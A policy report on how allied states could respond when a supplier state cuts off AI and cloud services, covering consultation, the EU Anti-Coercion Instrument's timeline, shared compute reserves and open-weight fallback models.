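Officials talk by secure link at eight on Saturday morning, in hour 11. Two other members received the same notice overnight and the remaining six did not, so the supplier state chose its targets. One of the six has a copy of the order because the company's European office is on its territory. It shares the contents without revealing who supplied the copy. By the end of the call everyone knows that three states have lost the service, that the order has no end date and that the company would prefer to keep its customers.

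The members spend the rest of the weekend looking for help. One has spare computing capacity at a public research centre, where Portuguese engineers could run an open-weight model. Another had hoped to process the scans through its own account with the company, but its contract forbids this. At noon on Sunday, in hour 39, the supplier state offers one of the three cut-off members an exemption in return for a separate security agreement. Under the clause, that member has to wait until ministers have met before accepting. Nobody can force it to wait, but accepting early would break a written promise in front of eight partners whose help it may want next time. It can also tell the supplier state that the clause prevents it from accepting before Monday.

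By nine on Sunday evening, in hour 48, six of the eight reports have arrived. Ministers meet at eight on Monday morning, in hour 59. They agree to ask the supplier state, in the same words, on what legal basis it acted, what would make it lift the order and whether other members should expect a similar one. Four members confirm their offers of help. Two will do nothing, and one of them would rather keep that off the record. The chair circulates the record that evening, in hour 72, with a published summary that gives the number of offers but not who made them.

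The model is still off, and doctors have spent three days sorting the scans themselves. Portugal has gained a reliable account of what happened, a few concrete offers and a short period in which the supplier state could not easily divide the group. Whether this helps much depends on how much spare capacity the other members had arranged before Friday. The clause also doesn't help if the supplier state belongs to the group, since its own officials would then be on the Saturday call.

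### Is a promise to talk enough?

The main advantages of a promise only to consult are that states will agree to it and can use it at once. Governments that would refuse to promise a response in advance may still promise to meet, which commits them to less than NATO's Article 5, the promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. A meeting needs only a request, while a joint sanction needs a legal basis and usually a vote.

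Consulting also helps allies agree on the facts. Governments that relied on different explanations of how the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost an email account, for instance, could hardly have acted together. A state that supplies minerals may know more about its customers than their own governments do. Institut Montaigne notes that China already makes foreign firms on its territory disclose detailed supply-chain information. The institute suggests that G7 states require the same firms to give equivalent data to their home governments in confidence.

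A promise to meet can also deter. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in ITIF's *G-7 Leaders Take Strong Stance on China* (2023) that the new platform showed a willingness "to collectively come to one another's defense". The Diplomat's *The Japan-South Korea-US Summit* (2023) described the Camp David promise as a "duty to consult" but stressed that it was not a new alliance. A supplier state that expects to face nine governments may hesitate to press one, but this deterrent effect will fade if a few meetings produce only a statement.

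Critics think this has already happened to the G7. Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the group's efforts "ad hoc" in *Designing Resilience* and wants the platform to move from sharing information to deterring coercion and responding to it. Otherwise, she writes, collective resilience will remain "a slogan rather than a capability". Talks can even make things worse if each government delays its own response while waiting for the others. Article 7 evidently addresses this danger by stating that consultations must not "unduly delay" the EU's own procedure.

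NATO's experience is the best answer to the critics, though only a partial one. The Article 4 meeting on Poland led to extra air defences in two days because the allies already had aircraft and a command to move them. A group of states facing a cut-off has nothing comparable unless its members have set aside computing capacity, or agreed on other measures, beforehand. The critics are right about most existing commitments, mainly because governments have prepared so little to decide on when they consult.

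A contact group on coercion would at least make consultation more regular. *Boosting Economic Security Collaboration Among G7 Economies and like-Minded Allies* (Barkin, Bassi and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 paper by researchers from the think-tank group that advises the G7, recommends building one on the 2023 platform. Its members would detect coercion early, exchange information about new threats, work with companies and compare what has worked. The paper claims only that a collective response would "possibly represent a robust deterrent". It also proposes including Australia and South Korea in the G7's early-warning arrangements, which makes sense given how much of the world's minerals and memory chips come from those two countries.

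Such a group would give the G7 permanent officials who work on coercion and know each other, which it badly lacks. But the proposal sets no deadline and gives members no right to call a meeting, so it would need something like the model clause to be useful if a cutoff came on a Friday evening. It also covers only coercion by "non-G7 actors", and less than four months after it was published, a G7 member cut off every ally at once.

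Crebo-Rediker wants the platform to continue without the United States if necessary. She also wants to anchor it in the OECD, whose permanent staff could keep the work going when governments change. But the OECD normally decides by consensus, and the United States is a member.

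## Who decides that coercion has taken place, and how long does it take?

Allies can meet as soon as one of them reports a loss. But to put pressure on the supplier state, they usually need a formal decision, called a determination, that the state has engaged in economic coercion. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has the most detailed procedure for reaching one. The EU has never used it, even when the United States threatened tariffs over Greenland in January 2026, so every estimate of its speed is based on the text of the law.

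### What counts as coercion

Under Article 2 of the European Union's regulation, economic coercion exists where a country outside the EU applies or threatens a measure "affecting trade or investment" to make the EU or a member state adopt, change, drop or refrain from a particular act, and so interferes in its "legitimate sovereign choices". Even expressing a position counts as an act, so pressure over a minister's speech could qualify.

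The law firm Houthoff points out in Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2026) that the conditions are cumulative. A measure that ruins an industry is not coercion if nobody meant to change a decision with it. To judge whether the conditions hold, the Commission and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, must take five things into account:

- how intense, severe, frequent, long and broad the measure is, and how much pressure it creates
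- whether the country has a pattern of interfering in this way, with the EU or with others
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty
- whether the country is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised
- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter through international coordination or adjudication

The regulation does not weight these criteria. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that the impact must be serious and that a threat must be credible.

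### From complaint to response

The Commission examines the measure on its own initiative or after receiving a substantiated request. If it finds coercion, it proposes a determination to the Council, which decides by qualified majority. This requires at least 55% of member states (currently 15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission then asks the other country to stop and offers talks, which can include mediation or international adjudication.

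If the talks fail, the Commission can choose response measures from a list that runs from customs duties to exclusion from public contracts. A committee of member states votes on them, again by qualified majority. According to *Positioning the Anti-Coercion Instrument in the Greenland Crisis* (von Daniels, 2026), a second vote on the measures would reverse the burden, so 15 states would have to oppose them to block them.

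Suppose the Commission had opened an examination on 12 June 2026, the day of the American order on the two Anthropic models, and everyone had taken the full time the regulation normally allows.

| Step | Who acts | Normal limit | Latest date | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Commission | 4 months | 12 October 2026 | The Commission can stop once it has the facts |
| Determination | Council | 8 weeks, at most 10 | 21 December 2026 | Ministers can prepare their vote during the examination |
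| Talks, and a decision on whether to respond | Commission, then a committee of member states | 6 months, as an indication | 21 June 2027 | Talks can be brief if the other side does not negotiate in good faith |
| Delay before measures apply | Commission | 3 months | 21 September 2027 | The Commission can set an earlier date |

The whole procedure would have taken a little over 15 months, while the American controls lasted 18 days. It could take even longer, because the regulation lets the Council act late if it explains the delay and lets the Commission take more time to decide on a response if it justifies the longer period.

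But most of the time limits are maximums, and a determined EU could move much faster. The Commission may study the likely effects of its response measures at any point, even while it is still examining the case. It can apply the measures without first calling on the other country to stop if a warning would spoil their effect. If the coercion is a threat, the measures apply from the day the other country carries it out. In January 2026 von Daniels, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, thought the EU could have measures in force over Greenland within four to six months if it began within two weeks, or sooner with enough political will. The Independent's *What are EU anti-coercion instruments?* gave a range from a few months to a year.

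Even a very fast process would have been too slow in June. If the Commission had taken two weeks to examine the case, the Council one week to vote and the talks another two weeks, the first measures would have come after 35 days, nearly twice as long as the controls lasted.

Some of this slowness is justified. The drafters wanted response measures to be a last resort, and each stage gives the other country a chance to back down before it loses anything. The procedure suits tariffs and boycotts that last a year or more, and would suit an equally long cut-off. But a hospital that loses its software needs help long before anyone has decided whether the supplier state meant to coerce the hospital's government.

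### Applying the test to the four situations

A cut-off comes closest to the EU's definition of coercion when the supplier attaches a demand. Ukraine is outside the EU, but if the United States had treated Poland as it treated Ukraine in March 2025, the Commission could easily have identified the demand to commit to peace negotiations. It would have been harder to show that the cut-off was "affecting trade or investment", because that phrase probably does not cover shared intelligence or satellite images that Washington buys and passes on. The Commission would have had to base its case on whatever Poland was paying for.

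Cutting off software usually meets this part of the test. A subscription to a foreign cloud service or AI model is trade in services, and an order that forbids the sale affects that trade even if the customer has not yet signed a contract. If the service comes from inside the EU, the Commission could still examine a cut-off that Washington ordered and an Irish subsidiary carried out, because the recitals to the EU's regulation include actions that a country takes through entities it controls or directs in the EU. The law gives much less protection to access that a government provides for free, which matters for allies whose armed forces depend on it.

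Threats count as well as cut-offs, but to act on the American ultimatum to the International Criminal Court, the Commission would have to show that Washington was also trying to change a decision of a member state, such as the Netherlands, which hosts the court. If the Commission began its examination on the day of the ultimatum, and both it and the Council took the normal maximum time, the process would end on 20 April 2027, 13 days after the ultimatum expires.

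The June order affected trade in services, but it came with no demand, so it probably falls outside the definition however serious the damage. Washington could also have invoked the fourth criterion, since the recitals list international peace and security among the legitimate concerns. The fifth would have counted against it, because Washington sent Anthropic the order without first trying to settle the matter with allies. But that criterion only helps the Commission judge whether a measure is coercive, and a failure to consult allies doesn't make up for the absence of a demand.

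A demand can appear later, or stay unspoken. Had American officials made access to the models depend on joining Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that the EU joined that month, the order would have begun to look like coercion. Nothing public suggests that they did. A supplier state can also state a security reason and a demand together. In November 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the MATCH Act, an American bill meant to align allies' export controls on hardware with American ones. He argued that allies should agree on such controls through consultation rather than have them imposed, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. If Washington threatened trade measures to make a member state adopt American controls, the demand would be explicit, and the dispute would be about whether the security concern was legitimate.

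The instrument covers only conduct that international law attributes to a state. The recitals list the main grounds for attribution: an organ of the state acts, the law gives a private body some governmental authority, a company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts the company's conduct as its own. The instrument therefore doesn't cover a company that refuses service for its own reasons, even if its government welcomes the refusal. Elon Musk's refusal to activate Starlink near Crimea in 2022 is an example.

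When a government has issued an order, the Commission doesn't need to ask whether the state was responsible, because the order is itself an act of the state. Responsibility is harder to establish when a government only makes a request, or when a company's lawyers are more cautious than the law requires. Planet Labs withheld images of the Iran war zone at the White House's request, and whether that request amounts to an instruction depends on what would have happened had the company refused. The American sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, were plainly a state act, but if Microsoft went further than they required, the extra restrictions might have been the company's own decision.

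The regulation has a slightly looser test for choosing whom to target in response. The Commission may aim measures at a particular company if the foreign government owns most of it or grants it special privileges, or if the company acts under that government's "direction or instigation". The Commission must first give the company its reasons and a chance to reply.

### Proving it

Governments that want to coerce quietly seldom put it in writing. *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, identifies the EU instrument's immediate catalyst as China's informal retaliation against Lithuania in 2021, in a dispute over Taiwan's office in Vilnius. *Tough trade* (Hackenbroich, 2022) reports that China also warned companies elsewhere, such as the German car-parts maker Continental, that they would lose the Chinese market if they kept trading with Lithuanian firms.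 This pressure "left no paper trail" and seems to have worked to some extent.

*The EU's "Trade Bazooka"*, a guide by the law firm Sidley, confirms that informal action and even inaction can legally count as coercion. So an export licence that never arrives could be coercion, but the Commission would have to show why it never arrived. China's rare-earth controls show how hard this is. *Beijing hold'em*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes licensing as still difficult after Beijing paused its second round of controls in late 2025. A licence might be slow because Beijing is pressing a particular government, because the first round of controls is working as written, or because the licensing office has too few staff.

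In such cases the Commission would have to infer the purpose from circumstances. The strongest evidence would be a delay that began days after a political decision, affected firms from one country while similar firms elsewhere got their licences, and ended when the decision changed. A slow or faulty AI service would need the same comparison. If customers in other countries saw identical faults, the most likely explanation would be an ordinary outage. A ministry can make this comparison far more easily if it was already logging its service's speed and accuracy before it became suspicious.

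Sometimes the motive for a cutoff is known, as when China cut supplies of goods with both civilian and military uses to seven European defence companies over Taiwan in April 2026, which ECFR's *How China’s silent coercion has Europe sanctioning itself* recounts. That month China also adopted rules telling its companies not to comply with EU investigations or sanctions, so the Commission can't count on suppliers for documents. The paper mainly warns that European officials drop policies in advance because they fear retaliation. If that is right, the most successful coercion leaves the Commission with no measure to examine.

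Companies under pressure may prefer to adapt to it. ECFR cites a survey in which 15% of European companies active in China considered moving more production there to cope with the export controls. The regulation's confidentiality rules are meant to make it safer to come forward, and the Commission must offer a secure tool for submitting information. Companies that ask for confidentiality must still provide a summary that can be shared, or explain why they can't.

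These protections are limited. If a country has cut off just one firm, a summary that omits the firm's name will still reveal who complained. If the Commission appeals publicly for evidence, it has to notify the other country that it has begun an examination. It can avoid this by asking companies and member states privately, but it will then hear from fewer of them. A determination that rests on secret evidence is also easier for the accused government to dismiss and harder for a hesitant minister to defend at home.

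### Should someone else decide?

The target itself could decide fastest, since it knows what it has lost and could declare coercion the same evening. NATO's Article 4 works roughly this way for consultations. But if the declaration obliged others to impose sanctions, one member could commit all of them to a trade war, perhaps over a dispute it had provoked. A target that hopes to get its service back may also not dare to accuse the supplier state. EU member states can't retaliate with trade measures on their own, since trade policy belongs to the Union.

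A vote of the members, as in the Council, involves the governments that will have to bear the consequences. When 15 of them agree that coercion has taken place, the supplier state has reason to believe they will act. But governments unaffected by the coercion may see only the risks of joining the response.

*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper by Lukas Schaupp for the Global Trade Policy Observatory, a research group, reports 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU member states since 2016. At most seven states were targeted or particularly exposed in any one episode, while a determination requires the votes of 15, and 12 of the 27 members do not appear in the data at all. In each of these episodes, the affected states would have needed the votes of others that had little to gain. A vote could still succeed, since states can support a neighbour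 out of solidarity, and the figures leave out coercion that nobody made public.

Schaupp would therefore move the determination from the Council to the Commission. Schaupp argues that fear of eventual retaliation already holds governments back at that point, even though neither an examination nor a determination imposes any cost on the other country. Member states would keep control over the response measures, where the real costs arise. The Commission would also have to open an examination when published indicators reached a certain level, much as complaints about dumped goods follow a set routine. Governments would share more of the costs that fall on the targeted state, and urgent cases would move faster.

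The change would fix a weakness. Under the present rules, a government can avoid a quarrel with Washington or Beijing by declining to recognise coercion, and the target then gets neither a response nor an acknowledgement. The Council's vote on determinations also seems to have been more a political bargain than a matter of principle. A Council of the EU document records a joint statement by the three EU institutions that giving the Council this power sets no precedent.

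But a determination carries more risk than Schaupp suggests. It is a public accusation that another government has broken the rules, and a demand that it stop. Von Daniels observed that the Trump administration seemed to regard even early talk of using the instrument as an escalation. If member governments expect the accusation to bring retaliation, they will object to the Commission making it without them. The Commission also has reason to be cautious, because it negotiates trade deals with the countries it would be accusing. It can already open an examination without a vote, but it has not done so.

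The indicators would help most with goods, because customs officials record their movements but not the loss of an AI model. The Commission could count the public bodies that lost a service, or the hours it was down, but those figures measure damage, and the June order failed the test because there was no demand. Schaupp proposes indicators only for criteria that can be measured, so somebody would still have to judge the motive. Removing the Council's step would also save at most ten weeks from a timetable of about 15 months, and most of any further saving would have to come from shorter examinations and talks.

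The EU may soon try a different shortcut. Šefčovič has announced a new instrument for 9 December 2026 that would restrict access to the EU market where the Union's interests require it. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that the instrument is expected to let the Commission act before an investigation ends. Politico reported in November, in an article translated by the Armenian site mitk.am, that under the plan then under discussion a decision would pass unless a qualified majority blocked it. An unnamed source told Euronews (2026) that the EU already handles duties on dumped or subsidised goods this way.

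Such a tool would avoid the question of coercion, which could make it useful against a cut-off without a demand. Its breadth is also its main danger, because governments that have to gather a majority to block a measure, perhaps within days, could end up in a trade conflict that most of them never supported. Eyal (2026), in *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China*, noted that EU leaders backed the idea in October without agreeing on what it would mean in practice. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, doubt that a new tool will be working before well into 2027. They argue that the EU already has a powerful instrument against coercion and lacks only the agreement to use it. That is largely true of the Greenland threats but less true of the June order, which the existing instrument probably couldn't have covered even if all 27 governments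 had wanted to use it.

An independent panel would have the least stake in whether coercion is found, so its finding would carry weight with countries outside the group and be harder for the supplier state to dismiss as politics. No existing court quite fits the role. The World Trade Organization can hear a complaint that a measure breaks trade rules, but not one about coercion itself, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail*. The Anti-Coercion Instrument allows the EU to submit a dispute to adjudication only if the other country agrees. A supplier state that cites national security is unlikely to show its evidence to foreign judges, who might then need a year to decide without it.

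A panel of engineers and lawyers appointed in advance could report within two or three days which services had stopped, on whose order and for which other customers, and leave governments to judge the motive. The allies could then match each response to the finding it requires. To lend a member computing capacity, they need to know only that its service is down. To take measures that would otherwise break a trade agreement, they need proof that the supplier state broke the law first, which justifies a slower decision by more governments.

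## How can allies keep a cut-off member's systems running?

Allies can lend a member computing capacity on the first day of a cut-off because doing so accuses nobody. Lending capacity belongs on a menu of responses, a list of measures that members agree on in advance and choose from later. The menu includes measures that support the affected member and measures that put pressure on the supplier state. Support usually needs no new law, but members have to prepare for it based on what one of them might lose.

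| What the member has lost | What allies can provide | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A rented cloud service | Space in another member's data centre | A current copy of the data, and software that runs without the old provider |
| An AI model used over the internet | Computing capacity and an open-weight model | Stored model weights, and tests on the member's own tasks |
| Supplies of new AI chips | Time on allied machines, or chips from a shared stock | Chips that members bought before the export ban |
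| Spare parts and repairs | Parts and engineers | Compatible equipment, and a list of who has what |

### Hosting a member's data and software

In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Luxembourg would keep a copy of Estonia's government data on secure servers, an arrangement known as a data embassy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, recommends that NATO promote data embassies among its members, mainly as protection against attacks. Such a copy would also help if a supplier cut Estonia off, provided that Estonian officials could open the data without that supplier's software.

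To restore a service, engineers need the application, its settings and a way for staff to log in, as well as the data. If staff sign in through the supplier's identity service, the order that stops the application can also lock them out of the backup.

Moving systems to another provider also takes time. Over a 10-gigabit connection at full speed, 100 terabytes take about 22 hours and a petabyte more than nine days, and after a cut-off the old provider may not let the customer copy anything. So a member has to keep its outside copy current. Software usually takes longer to move than data. A team that has rehearsed the move might restart a simple application within a day, but one that relies on a single provider's own databases and tools could need months of rewriting. Governments can shorten this by requiring new software to run on at least two providers' systems, and by actually switching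 over once or twice a year.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried out allied hosting in a four-hour exercise in London in September 2025. RUSI's *Cloud Interoperability Between Allies During Crisis* describes how 13 people from government and industry split into groups, each playing four small allies that feared an invasion. A friendly but neutral "Federation" was home to the big cloud companies and could block their services for particular uses, such as choosing targets for long-range strikes. Three of the allies had moved partly to the cloud. The fourth kept everything on its own servers, and most groups began by planning without it.

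Then the organisers announced large cloud outages, and the groups turned to the fourth country's old-fashioned servers as a fallback for all four countries. One group put its data embassies there before copying them to the other three. This suggests that a group is safer if its members don't all use the same systems, even though the differences make everyday cooperation harder. One group bargained with the cloud companies during the crisis, and its members later wished they had settled terms with the companies and the Federation beforehand. Microsoft paid for the exercise and several American cloud companies took part, so the groups unsurprisingly kept looking to cloud companies for help. The lesson about the fourth country's servers is more convincing because it doesn't serve Microsoft's interests.

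Secrecy rules could stop all of this, because the host's engineers may be able to see the guest's data and the guest's engineers need access to the host's network. Most of RUSI's participants expected governments to lower the classification of important systems once a war began, but a peacetime cut-off would not create the same urgency. CEPA found that even close allies Australia, Britain and the United States, partners in the AUKUS defence pact, had no common standard for approving computer systems, so their teams could not exchange even the least sensitive data or edit the same document.

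Writing a common standard would take too long, since one of CEPA's interviewees said this usually takes around two years at NATO. Members of a group could instead agree to accept one another's approvals for unclassified systems, and could clear a few dozen named engineers in advance. Secret systems would have to stay on their owner's machines.

### Reserving computing capacity

Email and databases run on ordinary servers, which a government can find or buy fairly quickly. AI models need accelerators, the specialised chips discussed earlier, which are so expensive that their owners keep them busy. A member that loses a hosted AI model also loses the machines it ran on, and may have nowhere to run a replacement even if one is ready. A compute reservation solves this by setting capacity aside in advance or by giving the member priority access to machines that others are using.

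Keeping idle accelerators in reserve is the simplest method and makes them available at once, but it is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $3 billion to $5 billion, so 2,000 would cost roughly $60 million to $100 million. Even when idle, they lose value quickly as faster chips come out.

A right to interrupt other users costs much less than keeping machines idle. Researchers and companies use the machines in normal times, under contracts that let the operator remove them when a member asks for the capacity. Cloud companies already sell discounted capacity on similar terms. This suits users who are training AI models or running scientific simulations, which can save their progress and resume later, but not a bank running live fraud checks. Clearing the machines takes some hours, and the contract must include the right from the start,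 or the operator will breach it by removing users. A sensible reserve would probably combine a small idle part for the first day with a much larger interruptible part.

Owners can also volunteer computing time. In 2020 American agencies, companies and universities formed a consortium to give COVID-19 researchers time on supercomputers. In about a year it brought together 600 petaflops of computing power from 43 members for more than 90 projects, without payments or contracts, according to Route Fifty (2021). Owners can act that fast when they all want the same thing, but in a cut-off some of them would worry about their own supply from the same country. A hospital also needs a service that runs every day, which is harder to promise than time for a research project.

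American officials wanted something more permanent. NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint from the office that coordinates federal research on computing, proposed a reserve that the government could activate in a national crisis. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSTC releases blueprint for COVID-inspired National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) compared it to the US Merchant Marine, the civilian fleet that carries military supplies in wartime. More than three years later, the agencies involved, including the Defense and Energy departments, were still at the stage of tabletop exercises and workshops, according to NITRD. Given how slowly one government has moved, a group of governments would probably struggle to set up such a reserve during a crisis.

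Members would have to agree on who pays the standing cost of having the reserve and the running cost of using it, which includes electricity and compensation for researchers who lose their place. It would be fair for all members to share the standing cost and for the member that calls on the reserve to pay the running cost, perhaps months later. If each state paid only for what it could spare, the states with the fewest machines would contribute least and might need the most. Members could also finance capacity by committing to buy time on new machines.

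Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests giving members of a joint AI programme access in proportion to their contributions, with a supermajority approving major allocations so that no member can dominate or block decisions alone. That works for a research programme, where a decision can wait a month. In an emergency reserve, each member should be able to draw a fixed amount without a vote, and only larger requests should need one.

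Priority tiers determine which systems get accelerators first when there are too few. The top tier might cover ambulance dispatch, hospitals, power grids and military operations, the next tier tax and benefit payments, and the lowest tier office assistants. Any government that is cut off will be tempted to put all its systems in the top tier. Members can limit this by listing their essential systems before a cutoff, with the number of accelerators each one needs, and letting other members question the list.

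### A worked example with six states

As an illustration, suppose six states each reserve 2,000 accelerators, for a pool of 12,000, and each state would need 9,000 to keep its AI services running if it lost its foreign provider.

| Members cut off at the same time | Accelerators needed | Share of the need that the pool meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 100%, with 3,000 to spare |
| 2 | 18,000 | 67% |
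| 3 | 27,000 | 44% |
| 6 | 54,000 | 22% |

The pool can cover a single member even if that member's own 2,000 accelerators are out of action, because the other five members have 10,000 in total. Each state would have to reserve 9,000 to get the same protection alone. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, the accelerators for six separate reserves would cost $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, compared with $360 million to $600 million for the pool.

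Pooling saves nothing if all six states are cut off together, as the allies were in June 2026, because each gets back only the 2,000 accelerators it put in. Whether 22% is useful then depends on the priority tiers. If the top-tier systems need fewer than 2,000 accelerators, ambulance and power grid systems keep running and the office assistants stop.

The group could prepare for that case by securing rights to interrupt other computing work. If each state could also redirect 7,000 accelerators that researchers normally use, all six would be covered, but a large part of their public AI research would stop until the cut-off ended. Members can also reduce the number of chips they need by moving simple tasks to smaller models.

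### What oil stocks can teach

The International Energy Agency (IEA) runs the best-known scheme for sharing a scarce import. Oil-importing countries founded the agency in 1974, after Arab producers cut their output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands, among others. Members that are net importers must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. Under the founding treaty, if one member's supply falls by more than 7% of its normal consumption, it absorbs the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest. Once the agency's staff establish that the threshold has been reached, sharing goes ahead unless a special majority of members votes to stop it.

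In the IEA's first fifty years, members never used the sharing rules. Instead, they released stocks together five times, the last two in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But a compute pool could copy parts of the design. A measurable loss triggers sharing, so nobody has to prove what caused it. The member in trouble bears part of the loss, which gives it a reason to cut its use before asking for help. Governments that oppose sharing have to organise a majority to stop it.

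Unlike oil, computing time cannot be stored, so any hour that a reserve's chips sit idle is lost. A compute reserve therefore costs money for as long as it exists, and its chips age, unlike oil. But use does not deplete it, since 2,000 accelerators can serve members for years, while a barrel of oil can be used only once. The IEA can measure its stocks in days of supply, but a compute reserve has to be measured by how many members it can serve at once.

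Oil is also easier to replace. During the 1973 embargo, oil companies rerouted their tankers so that the Netherlands received oil from other sources, which spread the shortage across many countries. A model that only one company runs can't be obtained elsewhere. Borrowing oil doesn't require a country to send its patients' records to the lender, as using an ally's model might. Most importantly, borrowed oil replaces what the importer has lost, while spare chips help a state that has lost a hosted model only if it has another model to run on them.

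### Shared stocks of chips and parts

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea jointly buy and maintain "strategic inventories of advanced accelerators". It gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese initiative developing AI models for robots and factories. Noetra has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Japan will own the data and the models, but the chips remain subject to American law.

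Stockpiled chips would be most useful to a project like this as spares. Some installed chips fail every month, and without replacements the cluster slowly shrinks. A few hundred spare accelerators, with matching memory and network parts, could keep it going for a long time. Stocks are a poor way to add new capacity quickly, because the chips still need a building, cooling and a large power supply, which can take years to arrange.

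American export rules also cover re-exports. If members kept a central stock of Nvidia chips in Germany, shipping some to Japan might require a licence from the government that had imposed the cut-off. They would do better to install spare chips in their own data centres and lend each other time on them over the internet. Washington could try to forbid that too, since in June it treated the remote use of a model as an export, but remote use would be much harder to stop than a shipment.

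Washington may therefore not see such support as neutral. Brookings expects that it might respond to such a coalition with licence conditions on chips or stricter terms in cloud contracts. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that called Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft seems to have been aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and it is unclear whether Washington sent it. But the wording is broad enough to worry a government considering joining a compute pool.

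### Open-weight models as a fallback

If a member has lost a hosted model, an open-weight model is the only replacement that no foreign company or government can switch off. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model takes far more hardware. Moonshot recommends linked groups of at least 64 accelerators, so the 2,000 accelerators that each state reserves in the worked example could run 31 copies.

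Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of a model's weights, because a website that distributes a model can close as easily as a hosted service. They also advise governments to have enough accelerators to run the model and to test switching to it regularly. They estimate that a state could run such models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt one to a national language for less than ten million.

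A fallback also has to be good enough. The clearest measurement is a joint test that the British and American government AI testing centres published on 23 July 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. It compared Kimi K3 with the best closed American models on two hacking tasks. One was to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The other was to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

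| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws where the model managed to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The gap is large but closing. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on the first task, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. However, newer closed models have come out since July.

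These figures cover only hacking and do not apply to translation or document search, where an older model may do almost as well. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even in cyber defence, much of the routine work, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the best model, but they worry that attackers may have a better model than defenders do.

The replacement also has to do the member's particular job. An open-weight model might sort scans well for the forty hospitals in the Portuguese example, but someone has to test it on real scans, and it may need approval as a medical device. Testing and approval could take far longer than installation. A hospital can do this work before a cut-off by running a second model in the background and comparing its results with the first model's.

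Open-weight models have political risks of their own. Most of the strongest ones are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next generation. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies objected, as did a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued for restrictions. Such restrictions could stop American cloud companies from running Chinese models for foreign customers. Allies that had stored the weights and had their own machines to run them on would be much less affected. Governments may also hesitate to use a model whose safeguards, in the July test, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

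European models would avoid some of these problems. A British consortium is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and planned to release it in late 2026. EU rules now allow free computing time for projects that develop open models near the frontier, as long as public authorities across Europe can use the results.

For many organisations, a second supplier would be a cheaper first step than any reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, as well as an open-weight model. A week before the June order, a US presidential memorandum similarly directed American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. A reserve is mainly useful when an order covers all American models or cloud services at once.

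### What exists in late 2026

Several allied programmes are building or sharing computing capacity, but none reserves a fixed amount for a member that has been cut off.

On 14 February 2026 Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists secure computing infrastructure, research and training among the areas of cooperation, but does not include a right to use a partner's machines in an emergency. Norway agreed to explore joining, and the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* lists access to computing capacity only as a possible area of cooperation. The alliance could still host a reserve of computing capacity, since its members trust each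 other and none of the dominant cloud companies is based in a member country.

Twenty-two NATO members have signed a letter of intent to buy shared cloud software for classified networks. In 2025, CEPA found that progress had been slow and that it was unclear who would set up the services. Shared software would make it easier to move a member's systems to an ally, but it wouldn't reserve any machines to run them.

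The EU has come closest. EuroHPC, a joint venture of the EU and participating countries, has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories", centres that give companies and researchers computing time and expert help. Its normal procedures for granting computing time would not suit a crisis. Medium-sized requests are handled in order of arrival, while large ones wait for a deadline and then for review by a panel of experts, according to a presentation from ADR Association (2025).

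But under Article 17(9) of EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation (on EUR-Lex), its executive director must grant direct access to the supercomputers when the Union asks for it for emergencies, crisis management or cases essential to the Union's security and defence. A foreign cut-off of hospital software could plausibly qualify as an emergency, and nobody would have to show that it was coercion.

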